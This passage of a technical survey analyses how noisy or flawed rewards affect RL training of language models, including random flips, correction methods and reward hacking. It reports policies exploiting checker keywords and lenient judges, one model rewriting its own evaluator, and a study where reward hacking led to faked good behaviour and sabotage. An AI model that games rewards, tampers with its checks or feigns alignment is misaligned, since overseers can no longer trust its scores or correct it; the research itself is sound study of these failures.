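Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work out where these updates lead. In the simplest version of their model, the policy gives a right response with probability p, and training adjusts a single number, the log-odds z of being right. Raising z slightly changes the log-probability of a right response at a rate of 1 - p and that of a wrong response at a rate of -p. Weighting these by how often each occurs and by its average advantage gives an average push on z of p(1 - p) times the advantage gap, J/σ̃. A small change in z in turn changes p by p(1 - p) times as much. With η for the learning rate,

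$$\frac{dp}{dt} = \eta\,\frac{J}{\tilde\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

Every factor except J is positive when p lies between 0 and 1, so the sign of J determines whether p rises or falls. If J is positive, p rises towards 1, however noisy the scores. If J is zero, the average update is zero and p drifts only because of random sampling. If J is negative, p falls towards 0 and wrong responses become dominant. Rad and colleagues conclude that noise changes the speed of learning but not its final outcome. They estimate that a J of 0.5 needs roughly twice as many steps as a J of 1, though the table above shows that this multiple changes during training.

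To test this, they trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems, using GRPO with groups of eight and no KL penalty. They treated the unit test results as correct and flipped them at random at chosen rates. The table shows the share of 594 validation problems the model solved on the first attempt after two passes through the training data. They ran each setting five times. Before this training, the model solved about 12.8%.

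| J | False positives | False negatives | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| -0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The direction of change matches the sign of J. The prediction that noisy runs eventually catch up with clean ones remains untested, because training stopped after 1,410 steps, when every noisy run was still behind. At J = -0.1, the model collapsed much faster than the formula implies, since such a weak signal should have changed it slowly. Rad and colleagues suggest that the failing model wrote longer responses, which hit the length limit and scored zero. This would add false negatives and lower J further.

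At J = 0.3, false positives do more harm than false negatives. GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the scores explains this better than the result Rad and colleagues link it to, that error shrinks as 1/t² without false negatives and as 1/t with them. That result favours the run without false negatives, which did worse. When most responses are wrong, false positives add many spurious 1s, which makes the scores vary more, so GRPO divides by a larger number. False negatives remove some of the few 1s, which makes the scores vary less. For a prompt that the model solves 12.8% of the time, the average update from a group of eight is about 25% larger with the false negatives than with the false positives. By symmetry, the two kinds of error do equal harm at a success rate of 50%, and false negatives do more harm above that.

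### Why the same J can cost nothing or 27 points

El Mansouri and colleagues also injected random flips and trained five models with Dr. GRPO, the variant that does not divide by the standard deviation. Their results vary far more from model to model. The table shows final accuracy in percent, measured against the true answers.

| Model and test | Clean | J = 0.7 | J = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | 74.3 | 69.4 | 62.2 |
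| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | 65.7 | 59.8 | 50.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, MATH | 48.9 | 39.7 | 34.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH | 52.8 | 51.0 | 52.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH | 52.2 | 39.5 | 24.9 |

At J = 0.3, Llama-3.2-3B lost 0.2 points and Qwen3-4B lost 27.4. The largest loss in the study was 30.7 points, for Llama-3.2-1B on GSM8K at J = 0.1.

The KL penalty, which Rad and colleagues left out of their experiments, explains part of the disagreement with the rule that noise only slows learning. Random errors multiply the differences between average scores by J, which has the same effect on the best policy as keeping perfect scores and raising β to β/J. If the reference model is right 25% of the time and β is 0.5, the best policy is right 71% of the time with perfect scores and 57% of the time at J = 0.7. More training cannot close that gap. But at β = 0.1 both figures are above 99%, so a KL penalty turns noise into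 a lasting loss only when the penalty is large relative to J. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that GRPO with a KL penalty also settles at a lower accuracy under noise, though still above the reference model's. Rad and colleagues reach a similar result when they add the penalty to their equation.

The training budget also matters, because if a run stops after a fixed number of passes, slower learning leads to lower final accuracy. Gupta and Joshi point out that El Mansouri and colleagues fixed the number of passes and trained without ratio clipping. In a short test, restoring ratio clipping raised the accuracy of the noisy run by about 6 points. Some of the reported drop in accuracy may therefore come from unstable updates rather than the weaker signal.

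J also describes only the average update, and two kinds of noise with the same average can differ in how much single updates scatter around it. Gupta and Joshi report that Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye flipped the scores of up to 15% of whole groups and kept the best validation reward within 2 points of the clean run. Flipping 10% of individual responses lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points, although J was higher (0.8 against 0.7). Tied groups may explain part of the difference. If eight responses are all correct, flipping the whole group leaves them tied, with advantages of zero. If each response instead has a 10% chance of being flipped, there is a 57% chance that at least one is. A single flipped response gets an advantage of -2.65, so training makes a correct answer less likely. These errors cancel out over many groups, but they add noise to the update in any one batch.

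Lv and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, with PPO by Gupta and Joshi's account, and flipped the scores for whole questions. With 40% of questions flipped, the average J is 0.2, and the model still came within four points of its result with clean scores. It failed to learn at 50%, where J is zero. Both results fit the theory. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30% of questions flipped, where J is 0.4 and learning should only be slower according to the formula. No analysis of J explains that collapse, or the gap between Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B in the table. A positive J is therefore weak assurance that a model will learn if it hasn't been tested under noise.

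### Error counts and error rates

Calculating J requires dividing the false positives by the number of wrong responses and the false negatives by the number of right ones, but published figures sometimes divide both by the total. Cai and colleagues checked 500 answers by Qwen2.5-Math-7B to MATH-500 problems. A rule-based checker wrongly rejected 52 and wrongly accepted none, while a judge model wrongly accepted 168 and wrongly rejected 81. They report the judge's errors as 33.6% and 16.2% of all 500 answers, and subtracting these from 1 would wrongly suggest a J of 0.50.

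The real J is close to zero. If 205 of the answers were right and 295 wrong, the false-positive rate would be 168/295 = 57% and the false-negative rate 81/205 = 40%, so J (1 minus both rates) would be 0.035. Any other split would give a lower J. Training the same model with the rule-based checker as the reward raised its six-benchmark average from 25.2% to 41.1%, while training it with a judge model raised the average only to 29.6%.

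### Correcting the update for known error rates

If the error rates are known, one can undo their average effect. The method that Cai and colleagues call backward correction solves the formula for the expected score to recover the intended reward:

$$\hat r = \frac{r - \text{FP}}{J}$$

With 10% false positives and 20% false negatives, the correction changes a score of 1 to 1.29 and a score of 0 to -0.14. A right response averages 0.8 × 1.29 - 0.2 × 0.14 = 1, and a wrong one averages 0.1 × 1.29 - 0.9 × 0.14 = 0, as intended. A service that clips scores to [-1, 1] would reduce the 1.29 to 1. The correction requires knowing both error rates, and it divides by J, which is 1 minus their sum. At J = 0.1, the two corrected scores are 10 apart and single updates become very noisy.

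The correction has no effect under standard GRPO because it only shifts and rescales the scores, and GRPO's advantage formula cancels both changes. Cai and colleagues therefore use the corrected values without dividing by the group's standard deviation. El Mansouri and colleagues either switch to Dr. GRPO or divide by an estimate of what the standard deviation would be without errors. If all prompts share one pair of error rates, subtracting the baseline in Dr. GRPO removes the shift, and the correction only divides every advantage by J. With plain gradient steps, dividing the learning rate by J and multiplying β by J would give the same update, so this version adds no information about which responses are right.

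El Mansouri and colleagues tested the method with real reward models, converting their scores to accept or reject. They estimated the error rates on 1,494 GSM8K examples, half of them with deliberately altered answers. The reward model AceMath-7B-RM accepted 2.0% of wrong answers and rejected 39.2% of right ones. With this reward model, the correction raised Llama-3.2-1B's GSM8K score from 52.5% to 59.2%. The other three combinations of language model and reward model gained 2.3 to 4.5 points. On a programming test, with a reward model that accepted 53% of wrong programs, the gains were 0.1 and 1.5 points.

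One of their comparisons suggests how much such results vary by chance. They also ran GRPO with corrected scores divided by the standard deviation of those same scores, which is algebraically identical to applying no correction. Accuracy should have matched the uncorrected runs, but with one reward model it was 72.8%, compared with 76.5% without correction, and with the other it was 73.1%, compared with 72.4%. They take the drop as evidence that the correction needs its adjusted standard deviation, but it is at least as good evidence that two equivalent runs can differ by nearly 4 points, which is more than several of the reported gains.

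Forward correction, also from Cai and colleagues, requires only the false-negative rate, FN. Instead of using the advantage formula, it multiplies a response's direction by FN if the score is 1 and by FN - 1 if the score is 0. With 20% false negatives, the weights are 0.2 and -0.8. If there are also 10% false positives, a right response gets an average weight of 0.8 × 0.2 - 0.2 × 0.8 = 0, and a wrong one gets 0.1 × 0.2 - 0.9 × 0.8 = -0.7. On average, training applies no direct push to right responses and makes wrong ones less likely, which makes right ones more likely because the probabilities sum to 1. The average update is J times what it would be without scoring errors.

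Forward correction weights each response by its noisy score minus a constant, and Cai and colleagues acknowledge that such a constant makes no difference on average. Raw noisy scores therefore give the same average update, so any benefit of forward correction has to come from how it behaves in finite batches. For example, a group in which every response scores 0 gives GRPO nothing to learn from, but forward correction still lowers the probability of every response in it.

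Cai and colleagues estimate the false-negative rate during training by sending a random 10% of rejected responses to TinyV, a small judge model. Suppose the rule-based checker accepts 40 responses and rejects 60, and TinyV overturns one of the six it receives. Scaling up from the 10% sample gives an estimated ten wrongly rejected responses out of 50 correct ones, a false-negative rate of 20%. This assumes that the checker accepts no wrong answers and that TinyV judges correctly.

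Across four models, this method raised the average score on six mathematics benchmarks by 1.4 to 2.4 points over the rule-based checker alone. When the researchers used TinyV only to overturn rejections, without changing the weights, three of the four models did worse than with the checker alone. This method's benefit is less clear when the model gets eight attempts per problem and needs one success, because two models improved and two declined slightly.

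Correction produced much larger gains in a test with artificial errors that depended on the answer's format. The false-positive rate was 20% for all formats, and the false-negative rate was 5% for safe formats and 45% for risky ones. Without correction, training lowered Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average from 20.3% to 17.6%. With correction, the average rose to 31.2% (backward) and 31.9% (forward). J was positive for both kinds of format, so the formula for random errors does not explain the decline. The errors were not strictly random, because they depended on the format and a fixed calculation on the text gave the same response the same verdict every time. The corrected runs also dropped GRPO's division by the standard deviation, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of that change from the effect of correcting for the error rates.

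Neither method helps if the scoring errors correlate with the model's own mistakes. Gupta and Joshi report that forward correction failed, even with the true error rates, when Zhu and Kang used a model's own wrong answers as the answer key.

### When random rewards raise accuracy

A reward that doesn't depend on the response has a J of exactly zero, so training on it should produce no improvement on average. In the coding experiment of Rad and colleagues, training at J = 0 gained 0.6 points. But Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards and raised its MATH-500 accuracy by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse with random rewards, and most of the Qwen gain disappeared on AIME 2025, a more recent mathematics competition.

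Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to ratio clipping, which they argue amplifies the model's existing tendency to reason in code. The clipping limits in PPO and GRPO can favour whatever a model already does. If a token has a probability of 0.9 and the limit is 20%, the upper limit is 1.08, which no probability can reach, so clipping never blocks updates that raise the probability. Updates that lower it stop having an effect below 0.72. Random rewards push the probability up and down equally often, but clipping blocks some of the downward pushes and none of the upward ones, so likely tokens become likelier. If reasoning in code is common and more accurate for this model, accuracy rises without any information from the reward.

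Wu and colleagues instead explain the gains from random rewards by contamination, where the test problems were in the model's earlier training data. On this view, training on random rewards makes the model better at recalling answers it has already seen. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On an uncontaminated benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains.

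Chen and colleagues dispute the clipping explanation. They calculate that the bias from ratio clipping is too small to provide a learning signal, and they also find gains from random rewards in models outside the Qwen family. They attribute these gains to the strength of the model.

Contamination best explains why the gain appears on MATH-500 and mostly disappears on a newer test, but it does not easily explain gains in other model families. The three studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models, and Gupta and Joshi consider the question open. Random rewards still produced almost three quarters of the gain from correct rewards on this model and benchmark. A 20-point improvement there is therefore evidence that a verifier works only if a second run with random scores improves less.

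## Systematic scoring errors and reward hacking

A scoring error is systematic if it depends on a feature of the response other than its correctness, such as its format, its length or a particular word. Unlike random errors, systematic errors involve a feature that the policy can learn to produce or avoid. If a feature earns undeserved reward, training can make that feature more common until the scored reward is high but the intended reward has stalled or fallen, which is called reward hacking. Ordinary training updates are enough to cause it, without any intention to cheat.

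### How an exploit spreads

Suppose a checker for arithmetic problems accepts any response that contains a certain word. This flaw doesn't affect training until the policy writes the word by chance. If the word appears in one of four responses to a hard problem, and all four answers are wrong, the scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0. GRPO then treats that response as if it had solved the problem. The update makes every token in it more probable, including the word, so the word appears slightly more often in the next batch and the process repeats.

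Let f be the share of responses with the feature, s₁ their average score and s₀ the average score of the rest. The calculation that gave the average push towards right answers under random errors also gives the push on the log-odds of the feature:

$$f(1-f)\,\frac{s_1 - s_0}{\sigma}$$

The factor f(1 - f) is 0.09 for a feature in 10% of responses and 0.001 for one in 0.1% of them, so training reinforces the common feature 90 times as strongly for the same s₁ - s₀. That difference must be positive for the feature to spread, meaning that responses with the feature must score higher on average than those without it. If the checker always accepts the feature, s₁ is 1 and s₀ is the model's accuracy without it, so the difference is 0.8 for a model that solves 20% of the problems and 0.1 for one that solves 90%. Exploits should therefore spread fastest when the model rarely succeeds legitimately.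 Gupta and Joshi report that Wu and Tang saw this in models that could overwrite their own evaluator, where hacking succeeded most readily when legitimate reward was scarce.

Once almost every response has the feature, almost every group ties, and the scores no longer favour right answers over wrong ones.

### Plateau or collapse

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested this on sums of three to six decimal numbers, where a program can always compute the right answer. They built errors into the checker and, for each kind of error, trained a fresh copy of each model for 500 steps with four responses per question. The table shows accuracy in percent on 500 new questions.

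| Checker used in training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| (before training) | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| Always correct | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts a random half of wrong answers | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects right answers in one common notation | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any response with a polite opening word | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any response with a word typical of program code | 0.6 | 2.0 |

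Random false positives lowered accuracy by only 3 to 6 points, even at a rate of 50%. With the polite word, accuracy rose, then leveled off about 20 to 40 points below the clean result. With the code word, Qwen's accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for the copy trained on correct scores and 20.6% before training. The plateaus and collapses also appeared across three random seeds and on a 32-billion-parameter model.

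Both keyword errors follow the same rule, but one is much worse because of what else the model does when it writes the word. After the polite word, the model usually continued with correct working. With the code word, it wrote something that looked like a program and then made up the program's output. Training reinforced this behavior along with the word.

Egashira and colleagues measure this with the conditional advantage of a trigger, which is the average advantage of the responses that contain it, calculated from correct scores. It is positive if those responses are right more often than the others. They then trained OLMo3-7B once for each of about 60 three-word phrases, with a checker that accepted any response containing the phrase. Four of these runs show the pattern:

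| Conditional advantage of the phrase | Share of responses with it at the start | Accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 0.27 | 12.1% | 68% |
| 0.21 | 5.1% | 72% |
| -0.14 | 5.9% | 89% |
| -0.13 | 12.8% | 2% |

Phrases that appeared with good answers led to plateaus whether they were common or rare. A common phrase that appeared with bad answers caused collapse, but a rarer one disappeared and did almost no harm. The formula above does not predict that last result, since the phrase still earned more reward than solving the problems. The formula assumes that training can adjust the feature independently. In a network, learning to solve the problems also changes the wording, which can remove a rare phrase before it spreads. All the phrases began in 5% to 15% of responses, so the experiment does not cover triggers that are rare in the ordinary sense.

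An instruction-tuned Qwen model never produced the code word during training, and it learned as if the checker were correct. A checker that ruins training for one model can therefore be harmless for another.

Error rates measured before training predict these outcomes poorly, and so does J, which combines the two error rates. Egashira and colleagues took the checker that accepted nearby answers and made it accept errors in only one direction, either too high or too low. This lowered the initial false-positive rate, but the trained models did worse, especially OLMo, apparently because a one-sided error teaches the model to overestimate or underestimate.

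### An exploit that works half the time

When the code word triggered acceptance only 50% of the time, the policy did not exploit it, and training was close to ideal. Gupta and Joshi attribute this to a conditional advantage that was too low, but conditional advantage uses correct scores and does not depend on how often the checker errs, so it cannot be the reason.

A more likely explanation is that the code word competes with honest attempts. If responses with the code word are nearly always wrong, they score about 0.5 on average. This is more than honest attempts earn at the start of training, when their accuracy is 20%, so the updates favor the word. Once honest accuracy passes 50%, the updates make the word less common. When the word is rewarded 80% of the time, honest accuracy has to rise much higher before this happens. Training was much slower in the 80% runs, and the Qwen run began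 to collapse but recovered after about 100 steps. Training can therefore remove an unreliable exploit if the model has another way to earn the reward.

### False negatives and trusted checks

Systematic false negatives did far less damage because the policy could learn to avoid them. In an extreme test, Egashira and colleagues rejected every answer that a language detector classed as English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to add repetitive English words that confused the detector. Both then improved at arithmetic, although users of a real system might object to either habit. If a checker rejects every answer in some domain, the model can't avoid the errors and learns nothing in that domain.

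For exploitable false positives, the researchers tried replacing the faulty checker with a correct one at regular steps. Using the correct checker at one step in ten was enough for runs that would have plateaued to keep improving, though more slowly. Preventing collapse required it at every second step. The model usually kept producing the trigger, which it had learned to combine with correct reasoning, and the faulty checker's false-positive rate still rose to 1. Once that happens, the faulty checker gives every response the same score, so all the learning comes from the steps that use the correct checker.

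This remedy suits tasks that have an accurate but slow or expensive check, such as a large test suite or review by a human expert. The fraction of trusted steps it needs depends on whether the exploit conflicts with doing the task well, which a designer may not know in advance.

### Judges that accept empty answers

Language models that act as judges also make errors that a policy can exploit. Gupta and Joshi report a run by Zhao and colleagues in which 94% of the policy's outputs became the same introductory phrase with no answer after it, because the judge accepted it. In experiments by Li, Wu and Liu, five of ten runs on mathematics problems collapsed within about 170 steps, mostly to empty outputs. The other five used the same judge and did not collapse, so whether a policy finds an exploit depends partly on chance.

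The time policies take to exploit a judge's biases varies. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a testbed that deliberately adds biases to a judge. Gupta and Joshi report that policies exploited six of the eight biases after 68 to 478 steps and never exploited the other two. Biases less closely related to the task took longer to exploit. A short trial run without hacking is therefore weak evidence that a judge is safe for a longer run.

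Li and colleagues repaired their judge by training it on outputs it had wrongly accepted. Over ten runs, the average number of false positives during training fell from 655 to 42, and the repair prevented all eight collapses seen on two datasets. But the repair covered only known errors for one pair of policy and judge, and a further search found new outputs that the repaired judge wrongly accepted 9% to 31% of the time.

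Designers can also look for scoring errors before training. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) generates wrong responses designed to expose errors in a checker. One faulty mathematics checker accepted 83% of them, often because the right number appeared before a wrong final answer. A strict version accepted none. Because these cases were specially built, the 83% rate doesn't predict how often a policy would exploit the weakness.

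A policy can also earn undeserved reward by modifying its evaluator, if it has write access. In Wu and Tang's experiments, as Gupta and Joshi describe them, early attempts at this failed and became rarer, but later ones succeeded. Phi-4-mini eventually hacked the evaluator in 99.9% of its responses and solved only 1.2% of the programming problems. Wu and Tang found a direction in the model's internal activations that tracked this shortcut, and they reduced the advantage of responses that scored high on it. Hacking fell to 24.9% of responses, and the share of problems solved rose to 12.0%. Preventing the policy from writing to the evaluator's files would prevent this kind of hacking.

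### Leaky tests

Some systematic false positives don't give the policy an exploit that works across tasks. For example, a weak test suite may always accept one particular wrong program that is useless for any other task.

In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) measured the effect on 250 short Python tasks from the MBPP collection. Each task comes with about three tests, and an extended version, MBPP+, adds about 105 others. Zhang trained one set of models on the original tests and another on the extra tests, using the same tasks, five random seeds and 400 steps of GRPO for both. The main model was Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B.

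The models trained on the weak tests earned 8.37 points more reward during training. On held-out tasks scored with the extra tests, they were only 0.20 points behind, with a 90% interval from 0.42 ahead to 0.74 behind. False positives made up about 15% of the rewarded programs both early and late in training. They also did not become more common in 800-step runs on two other models, though for one of these the statistical test was too weak to detect a modest rise.

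Zhang also examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that had failed the extra tests. About 48% were wrong, and the rest failed for other reasons, such as mistakes in the extra tests. In 12% of the groups with at least one accepted program, every accepted program was a false positive, so all the positive advantage went to code that had failed the extra tests.

Training still did not spread these errors, and the equation for exploits suggests why. When a group contains both a right program and a wrong one that passes the weak tests, both score 1, so the wrong program gets no more reward than the right one. The wrong programs also had little in common. On the task with the most persistent false positives, all 55 confirmed wrong programs were different. For nine of the 11 most persistent errors, the same wrong outputs were at least as common before training among programs that passed the weak tests.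 The models therefore seem to have kept making existing mistakes that the weak tests missed, rather than learning a new strategy.

The loss on held-out MBPP tasks was small, but both sets of models improved by less than 3 points on those tasks, so there was little improvement for bad rewards to reduce. The statistical upper bound on the gap between the two sets, 0.75 points, is about a quarter of that improvement. Zhang limits the claim to short runs on models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and a stronger model with more to gain from training might lose more.

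Repairing the tests mainly makes the training reward a more accurate measure of progress, and a designer can find the worst suites with little effort. Zhang drew 16 programs per task from the untrained model and recorded how many passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. On the tasks flagged by this check, 46% of the programs rewarded in training were false positives, compared with 2% on the others. Zhang calculated that repairing the 18 worst suites would remove about half of all false positives, though in some of those 18 the extra tests are at fault and need repair as well.

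### Wrong answer keys

A perfect checker still gives wrong scores if the answer key is wrong. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, studied answer keys made from a model's own mistakes. They started with an existing dataset of supposedly wrong answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B and found that 16.4% were right or not reliably wrong, which had inflated earlier results with the dataset. They removed these and trained the same model on the remaining 12,769 problems.

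Training with every answer key wrong lowered accuracy by 9.0 points on MATH-500 and by 8.5 to 10.0 points on competition problems, compared with training on clean data. The drop in accuracy grew steadily with the share of wrong keys, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 points at 100%, averaged over five benchmarks.

With these errors, both conditions for an exploit hold on each training problem, because the model often samples the wrong answer and that answer earns a higher reward than the right one. The average training reward was 149% higher than with clean keys, because the model reproduced its own habitual mistakes more easily than right answers. But the policy has no single exploit that works on every problem, so Gupta and Joshi are only partly right to class these errors with leaky tests, as ones the policy cannot trigger.

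When each model had a single attempt per problem, the model trained on wrong answer keys slightly outperformed the untrained one. The theory of random errors predicts that accuracy should instead fall towards zero, because J is negative when right answers always score 0 and some wrong ones score 1. Accuracy may have held up because rewarding a wrong answer to one problem teaches the model little about other problems, whereas habits such as putting the final answer in the required format carry over. A reward for format alone did at least as well as the wrong keys. Given several attempts per problem, the model trained on wrong keys solved up to 6.1% fewer problems than the untrained model, so training had narrowed its range of answers.

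Using random integers as answer keys was even worse, leaving the model 6.7% to 27.8% below its starting accuracy. Almost no response matches a random key, so when a single response in a group of 16 matches by chance, it has an advantage of about 3.9. The resulting large updates towards arbitrary answers may explain the drop in accuracy.

Better algorithms did not make up for wrong answer keys, but correcting the data helped. When half of the keys were wrong, none of five GRPO variants improved on the basic version by more than 2% on all benchmarks. Zhu and Kang found that 372 of 600 training examples from BIRD, a dataset for translating questions into database queries, needed correction. Models trained on the uncorrected examples were 5.7% to 12.1% less accurate than those trained on the corrected ones.

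### Overoptimised reward models

A trained reward model's errors are usually gradual, such as a slight preference for longer responses, and the policy can exploit them a little at a time. A single word seldom guarantees a high score. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the effect of exploiting a reward model's errors in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of the intended reward and trained smaller reward models on its labels. They then optimised policies against the smaller models and tracked the scores the large model gave them.

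They measured distance from the starting model as d, the square root of the KL divergence. Two simple curves fitted the gain in intended reward, R. One is for reinforcement learning, and the other for best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest score:

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \gamma \log d), \qquad R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \gamma d)$$

The constants α and γ differ between the two methods and between reward models. Roughly, α describes how well the score guides the policy at first, and γ how quickly that guidance fails. Setting the derivative to zero locates the peak:

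| Method | Distance at the peak | Gain at the peak | Distance at which the gain is gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | exp(α/γ - 1) | γ exp(α/γ - 1) | exp(α/γ) |
| Best-of-n | α/(2γ) | α²/(4γ) | α/γ |

With α = 1 and γ = 0.4, for example, reinforcement learning reaches its best intended reward at a KL divergence of 20, and the policy is back to its starting quality at 148. The small reward model's score keeps rising for most of that range, so the training curve doesn't show the decline. Gao and colleagues found that the constants changed smoothly with the size of the reward model, and that larger reward models led to higher peaks. In their runs, a KL penalty worked much like stopping early, because it did not improve the intended reward at a given KL divergence.

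Recent work confirms that the intended reward can rise and then fall. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer medical questions, using a weak language model as the judge. The model's score on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the score the judge gave it kept rising. With a strong judge, the benchmark score was still improving when training ended. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters exploited the weak judge about as much as the smaller one, which agrees with Gao and colleagues' finding that policy size has little effect.

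But one smooth curve does not describe every failure. In the arithmetic experiments, the same rule produced plateaus with some keywords and near-total collapse with others. With the judge that accepted empty outputs, only some of the identical runs collapsed. The curves describe gradual biases that every run encounters, but a formula in d does not account for whether the policy discovers a sudden exploit.

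Stopping at the peak requires an estimate of the intended reward. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) grades the policy every 20 steps with both the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family, and tracks the gap. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no second judge. They give the policy the grading criteria, have it generate responses, and measure how much less probable those responses are without the criteria. The difference shrinks while the policy is learning to meet the criteria without being given them. In all four of their main runs, this signal peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the strong judges' score.

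In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) try to repair a policy after it has learned to hack. The formula that gives the best policy for a reward can be reversed, so they can infer what training rewarded from how the model's behaviour changed. They train a network to recover that reward, break the reward into features, and look for features unusually strong in known examples of hacking. Further training then removes or penalises those features. They report identifying hacking features with over 90% precision while keeping the model's other abilities within 3% of the original. The method needs examples of the hacking, so it can't find a kind that nobody has noticed. Bounding the reward from a reward model is another remedy, and a later section compares it with hard clipping.

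### A bad judge or a bad rubric

All the errors so far are failures to measure what the designer asked for. A reward function can also measure exactly that and still fail because the designer asked for the wrong thing. *Reward-Driven Summarizer*, a tutorial from Fireworks, which sells tuning, starts with a reward of 1 for any summary of at most 50 words and 0 for anything longer. Given a news report of a fatal explosion, the tuned model wrote a ten-word summary that left out almost everything but earned the full reward of 1. The tutorial then rewards overlap with the source text, which produces a string of fragments. Later it rewards fluent wording and overlap with a list of key facts, which produces a readable summary. Even the final version has a flaw, because the stated limit is 50 tokens but the code counts words.

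For open-ended tasks, designers often write a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for each prompt. A judge model marks each criterion as met or not met, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. The score can be wrong because the judge misapplies a criterion or because the criteria omit something important. Mahmoud and colleagues separated the two causes by training Qwen2.5-7B with either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B) and using a panel of three frontier models only for evaluation.

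The judge's errors were measured as the share of criteria newly marked as met by the training judge since the previous checkpoint that the whole panel rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% on medical questions and between 19% and 28% on science questions, with no upward trend. A better judge therefore reduced these errors substantially but did not eliminate them.

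Both judges made the same kinds of mistake, but the weak one made about seven times as many. They gave credit when a response met only part of a criterion, merely implied a required statement, or was on the right topic but lacked the specific point. The proportions of these mistakes hardly changed during training. As with leaky tests, the policy seems to have gained credit from more of the errors that were already there, but here the errors became more frequent. Partial or vague answers can earn undeserved credit on almost any prompt, whereas a wrong program that passes a weak test earns it on only one.

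To isolate the rubric's errors, the researchers had the panel's three judges compare the original and tuned models' answers to the same medical questions. The judges preferred the model tuned with the strong judge on 85.8% of the questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, the tuned model scored 1.07 points higher than the original for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

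The rubrics' contents may explain this. Criteria that reward a response for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, made up 90.2% of the weight, while those that check whether claims are true or that forbid something made up 8.6%. Training raised the share of the first kind that the model met from 27.6% to 42.5%, but the share of the second kind fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. It is much easier to list what a good answer should include than every way an answer can be misleading or padded.

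HealthBench has a similar imbalance, with 76.1% of its weight on things a response should contain, so it may fail to penalize the same flaws. The rise in its score under the strong judge is therefore compatible with the panel liking the answers less.

Mahmoud and colleagues ran each setting once and did not test whether changing the weights would reverse the result. The judges without a rubric are also language models with their own biases. Gupta and Joshi describe a study by Liu and colleagues in which policies trained with reasoning models as judges learned to write responses that also scored undeservedly high with the stronger model used for evaluation. In Mahmoud and colleagues' study, overall quality on medical questions fell by 0.95 points with the strong training judge and 2.26 with the weak one, but even the strong judge could not penalise what the rubric didn't mention.

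Repairing the rubric means changing what it rewards. Gupta and Joshi report that Gunjal and colleagues compared rubrics written with and without access to a reference answer. Policies scored 35.9 on HealthBench when trained on rubrics written with the reference answer, and 32.0 when trained on rubrics written without it. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest adding criteria against specific faults, giving those criteria more weight, and updating the rubric as the policy changes.

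### When hacking affects other behaviour

Reward hacking can also change how a model behaves outside the task where it learned to hack. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on tasks from Anthropic's own training where such cheating worked. Besides learning to cheat, the model began to fake good behaviour, cooperate with malicious users and attempt sabotage, none of which the training had rewarded.

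Standard safety training on chat conversations made the model behave well in chat, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent. Three other measures worked: preventing the cheating, making the safety training more varied, and telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable. The last of these stopped the wider misbehaviour even though the model still cheated, which suggests that the damage came from learning to do something the model treated as forbidden. This may not happen in the leaky-test experiments because, as Zhang notes, the wrong programs there look like honest attempts.

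## Which properties of a reward function predict the tuned model's quality

The most reliable way to test a reward function is to tune a model on it, but tuning takes a lot of compute, so designers usually start by measuring the function's accuracy on a fixed test set. Accuracy is how often the function's scores agree with people's judgments of the same responses. It is only a rough predictor of the tuned model's quality, because it doesn't measure how widely the scores separate good responses from bad ones, and because the function's accuracy on the policy's own responses can change as the policy improves.

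### How far accuracy predicts the result

In *VerifyBench* (2025), Yan, Jiang and colleagues tested judges on 1,000 questions, each with a reference answer, one right response and one wrong one. They then used four of the judges as reward functions to tune Qwen2.5-3B on mathematics problems with GRPO. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, judges with an accuracy of 81% or less made the model worse, and those with 92% or more improved it.

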